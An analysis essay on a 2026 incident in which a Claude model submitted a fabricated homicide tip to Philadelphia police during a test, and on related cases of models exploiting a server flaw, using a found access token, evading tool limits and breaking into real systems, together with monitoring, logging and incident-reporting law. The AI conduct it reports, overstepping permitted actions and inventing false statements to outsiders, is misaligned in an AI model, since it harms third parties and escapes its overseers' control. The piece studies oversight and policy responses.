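Monitoring users helps only when a user causes the danger. On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. No attacker had tricked the model, no customer had broken a rule, and the police did not know that software had written the tip. Coordinated disclosure requires someone to notice a flaw, a takedown notice requires someone to find an item, and a ban requires someone to have an account, so all three are hard to apply to a case like this.

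### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic disclosed the tip on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company had searched records of its tests and of its own staff's use of Claude, and it described four kinds of unintended action on other people's websites:

- Running commands on a server. Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool that a university hosted but couldn't reach it. The model found a flaw in the university's software and used it to run commands on the server.
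- Submitting sensitive forms. Besides the police tip, a model sent forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.
- Reaching restricted data. During an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 picked up an access token (a digital key) from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.
- Getting around limits on its own tools. Several models used link-shortening services to fetch web addresses that were too long for the tool Anthropic had given them.

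Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and, to its knowledge, involved no customer data. It calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it looks for a way past the obstacle instead of stopping. Training may encourage this. Park (2026), summarizing the report for a Korean developer forum, explains that models learn many skills by trial and error in practice environments that have loopholes. A model rewarded for using a loophole may look for loopholes elsewhere.

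The police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

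Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing sample content and not trying to mislead anyone. That may be right, but a detective who read the tip would have had no way to tell. The tip did little damage because the police website marked it as spam and nobody passed it to investigators.

### Seventy-two days before anyone noticed

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. The company told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), though Anthropic's report gives October 8. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Their complaint is fair, but nearly all of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The company went public within 11 days of discovering it, much sooner than CERT/CC's 45-day deadline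 for software flaws.

Anthropic had a record of the test all along. But it runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times to measure average performance, and nobody can read all the transcripts. Searches can also miss incidents. In an earlier investigation, in July, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. In August it realized that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January.

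Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. At five minutes each, reviewing the 9.2 million by hand would have taken more than 380 full-time staff a year, so Anthropic had little choice but to use software. But a model that checks other models from its own family may share their blind spots. It is reassuring that the review found the four known cases again, though four are too few to show how often it misses one.

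Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This is a simple and effective way to protect third-party websites, but it makes some tests less realistic. A company can hardly measure how well a model finds obscure facts on the web without letting it search the live web, and results from an offline copy are hard to compare with other developers' results.

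The public learned of the tip because Anthropic chose to publish it. In a similar case in May, Google's Gemini model guessed passwords to get into three real companies' websites during a security test, but Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a report in *The Verge*. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, a former head of CAISI, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for credible outside verification.

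### What each procedure would have done

Coordinated disclosure would have helped with only part of one case. The university's software had a flaw that its staff could fix once they knew about it. Anthropic did something similar to an embargo when it withheld the names of affected organizations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. But fixing one server doesn't change how Claude behaves on the next one. In the Philadelphia case, the website had no flaw to fix, because the form worked as the police intended. The tendency to overstep was in the model, and Anthropic was both finder and vendor, so nobody else could set a publication date.

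A researcher safe harbor, or a reporting tool such as FLARE-AI, helps only if an outsider has seen something to report. Sometimes one has. The operator of a link-shortening service reported Claude's use of it, as Park notes, although Anthropic had already found the behavior. Outside testers can also see misbehavior if they run the model themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately turned on and the usual cyber safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its findings in August. Those conditions were unusual, so the rate of one run in five is a poor guide to everyday use, but the exercise shows that an outsider with enough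 access can find such behavior in a few dozen attempts.

Notice and takedown would have come closest to working for the tip, which was an item in a database that the police could delete without asking anyone. But the police could not have complained about it, because they didn't know it was false or where it came from. In the other cases there was usually nothing to remove, because the commands had already run on a server or a model had already read the data.

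A trust-and-safety team would have had no customer to suspend, because Anthropic had set the task itself. Closing the session would not have affected other copies of Haiku 4.5, which have the same weights. On the receiving end, spam filtering, one of the oldest forms of content moderation, probably kept the tip from reaching detectives. That gives some support to people who want stronger defenses outside the model, though a filter will catch fewer false tips if future models write more convincing ones.

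Platform immunity offers even less protection, because nobody outside Anthropic supplied the information. Anthropic's own model wrote the tip after the company's test led it to the page.

### Hijacked agents and agents that overstep

Security procedures work fairly well when an outsider hijacks an agent, because there is an attacker, a victim and a way in. A company can often close the way in by changing the software around the model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. Several flaws in agents already have CVE numbers, including EchoLeak, which let an attacker extract data from a workplace assistant. Each report gives the company something specific to work on, even if the model remains just as easy to fool.

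When an agent oversteps on its own, there is no hostile message to find and block. The persistence behind this behavior is also useful, because people want an agent that tries a second method when the first one fails. Developers therefore have to teach the model to distinguish accidental obstacles, such as a broken link, from deliberate restrictions, such as a paywall.

The four break-ins fall between these two kinds of case. A testing partner had built exercises in which Claude was to attack a simulated network, and had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error connected it to the real internet. Nobody hijacked Claude, but it was following an instruction to attack, so its behavior was not wholly unprompted. Anthropic then edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a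 greater chance of real harm. Anthropic describes the models' actions as misaligned but narrow, because the models kept working on the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they did. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack. The October cases make that less reassuring, because several involved ordinary tasks and one involved a researcher's real project.

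The affected organization may not be able to tell at first whether it is dealing with a misbehaving AI agent or a criminal's attack. An administrator who finds strange commands on a university server will probably look for a criminal. Without a way to trace the commands to an AI company, the administrator can't know whom to ask for an explanation.

### What an agent incident report should record

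In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry to ask what a useful report on a compromised agent would contain. They concluded that existing report forms suit a system that takes one input and gives one output. With an agent, the cause may lie many steps before the harm, in a web page it read, a tool it called or a message from another agent. The combination of components can also fail even when each one works as intended.

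The experts' list is long, but most of it fits into five groups. The last column applies them to the Philadelphia tip.

| What to record | Why it matters | In the Philadelphia case |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of actions, including what the agent read and its written reasoning | The last step may make no sense without the earlier ones | The model reached a random page, invented a task and sent the form |
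| Autonomy allowed and autonomy used | The design may give a person control that nobody exercises in practice | The rules barred logins and purchases but said nothing about forms |
| Tools available and tools used | An agent may use a permitted tool in an unexpected way | The model could submit forms as well as read pages |
| Identity, permissions and who delegated the task | They show on whose behalf the agent acted | Anthropic set the task; the tip carried no name |
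| Other agents and their messages | A fault can arise between agents | Anthropic mentioned no other agent |

Many computer logs would not be enough to answer these questions, even if a company kept them. A log may record where on the screen an agent clicked but not that it clicked the "approve" button, which an investigator needs to know. Pustozerova and colleagues call this the semantic gap. They also distinguish what a company should store from what it should disclose. A full log may contain personal data, trade secrets and working passwords, so a public report should include much less than the stored evidence.

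How long companies keep logs also matters. EU rules for some AI systems require at least six months, but the experts warn that this may be too short to catch a slow attack. Anthropic's experience suggests it may also be too short for accidents. The company found the January break-in in August, and might never have discovered it if it had deleted its logs after six months.

The study is a limited guide to misbehaving agents because it collects expert opinion, and nobody has yet tested whether investigators using the list solve more cases. It also concentrates on attacks. Security work aims to protect a system from outsiders, but a misbehaving agent is itself a danger to them. Pustozerova and colleagues say their description of the agent could cover both cases, and they cite the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as examples. That seems right for most of the list. But when nobody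 attacked the agent, a report should also include its exact instructions, any restrictions it encountered, and how often it repeats the behavior when given the same task again.

### When cheating spreads between agents

In some systems, one agent hands out work to others. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a jailbreak or a malicious instruction can pass from agent to agent through their ordinary messages. Agents can also coordinate badly, come into conflict or collude.

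Removing one misbehaving agent may therefore not be enough. Suppose one agent in a team of ten picks up a malicious instruction and copies it into notes that the other nine use. Shutting down the first agent would leave the other nine using the same notes. The company would have to stop every agent that had read them, clear the notes, and check the work the team had finished. The same could happen without an attacker if an agent wrote down a forbidden shortcut it had found.

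Anthropic's four break-ins did not spread this way, since each involved a single copy of Claude that did not try to coordinate with others. There is still good reason to include messages between agents in an incident report, because an investigator who examines only the agent that caused the harm may miss the one that started it.

### Treating a model as an insider

Security teams have long limited the damage that employees with valid passwords can do, without having to know whether an employee made a mistake, took a shortcut or fell for a fraudster. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Pustozerova and colleagues report a similar view among security researchers, who would treat the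 model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules in the surrounding system.

This approach transfers well because it doesn't depend on a motive. The same restriction protects against a hijacked agent and one that oversteps.

Least privilege, the first practice, means giving each user or program only the access that its task requires. In Philadelphia, Anthropic relied on written instructions that had a gap. A browser that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the tip regardless of the model's behavior. Least privilege has to cover the network as well as the company's own passwords. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token on a public website, so a careful list of the keys Anthropic had issued would not have included it. Limiting an agent to approved sites would have helped more, though it would also make the agent less useful for open-ended research.

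Logging is the second practice. Anthropic could reconstruct the incidents in detail from its transcripts, but nobody looked at the log of the Philadelphia test for 72 days. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent might alter records to hide what it did.

The third is the ability to stop a task before it does damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model probing or escaping its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That could have reduced a delay of weeks to seconds. In tests, tools that Anthropic had built by October blocked every case in its new report. As with jailbreak filters, success against known cases is weak evidence about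 unfamiliar ones. Anthropic says alignment training alone is not yet enough, and it is moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment.

The insider comparison has limits. Most employees take into account that they could lose their job or go to prison. A company cannot threaten a model with either in any ordinary sense, so it cannot rely on deterrence and needs stronger prevention. An employee is also one person working at human speed, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weakness. Requiring two approvals for a risky payment therefore loses much of its value if both approvers are copies of one model. Human approval works better when it is reserved for a few serious actions, such as sending a message to the police, because a person asked to approve every click will soon approve without reading.

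### What the incident-reporting laws cover

Containment is the company's own responsibility, and until recently the company also decided whether to tell anyone when containment failed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI that include incident reporting. California's law is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. New York's is the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details.

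| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Mainly death, injury or catastrophic harm involving a frontier model, plus some deception of the developer by its model | Largely the same | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
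| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |

Illinois adds incident reporting to the yearly audits in the act that replaced its abandoned liability shield.

California's definition covers agent misbehavior only narrowly. A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. None of the actions in Anthropic's October report seems to qualify. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 didn't cover that either, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the gap a mistake.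 OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen the law after the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The EU has a similar gap. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that its separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems depends on harm, not on whether someone compromised the system. If an agent entered a stranger's server and left without doing damage, the provider might not have to report it to anyone. The requirements for high-risk systems have been delayed to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

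California's rules cover internal use of AI models more clearly than the EU's do. California's list of incidents isn't limited to released models, and large developers must also send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The EU's rules apply to models that a company has put on the European market, so their effect on a model that never leaves the company is less clear. Coverage of internal use matters because many of the known cases of misbehavior happened in tests or during staff use.

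The public will see little of what companies report. California keeps individual reports out of its public-records system, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services is to produce a yearly summary with anonymized, combined figures. The most detailed public accounts so far are those companies have chosen to publish. Confidentiality helps if it makes companies more willing to report. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation, where staff must report certain safety events, the authorities remove names, and honest reporters don't face punishment. Aviation also collects reports of near misses, which are more common than crashes and offer many of the same lessons.

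A law on that model would cover any case in which an agent enters an outside system or deceives an outsider without permission, whether or not anyone is harmed. Companies could report minor cases, such as those involving shortened links, in batches so that officials aren't overwhelmed. The affected organization should still hear about its own case promptly, even if it is minor, since it may need to fix a vulnerability or correct a false record.

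Even under a wider definition, the Philadelphia police would still have had to wait, because California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. Anthropic would easily have met a 15-day limit. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents, and a company that searches its records less often will have fewer to report. Lawmakers could instead require developers to check the transcripts of any test with live internet access within a fixed time, such as a week. Anthropic would then have had to check the Philadelphia transcript by July 25.
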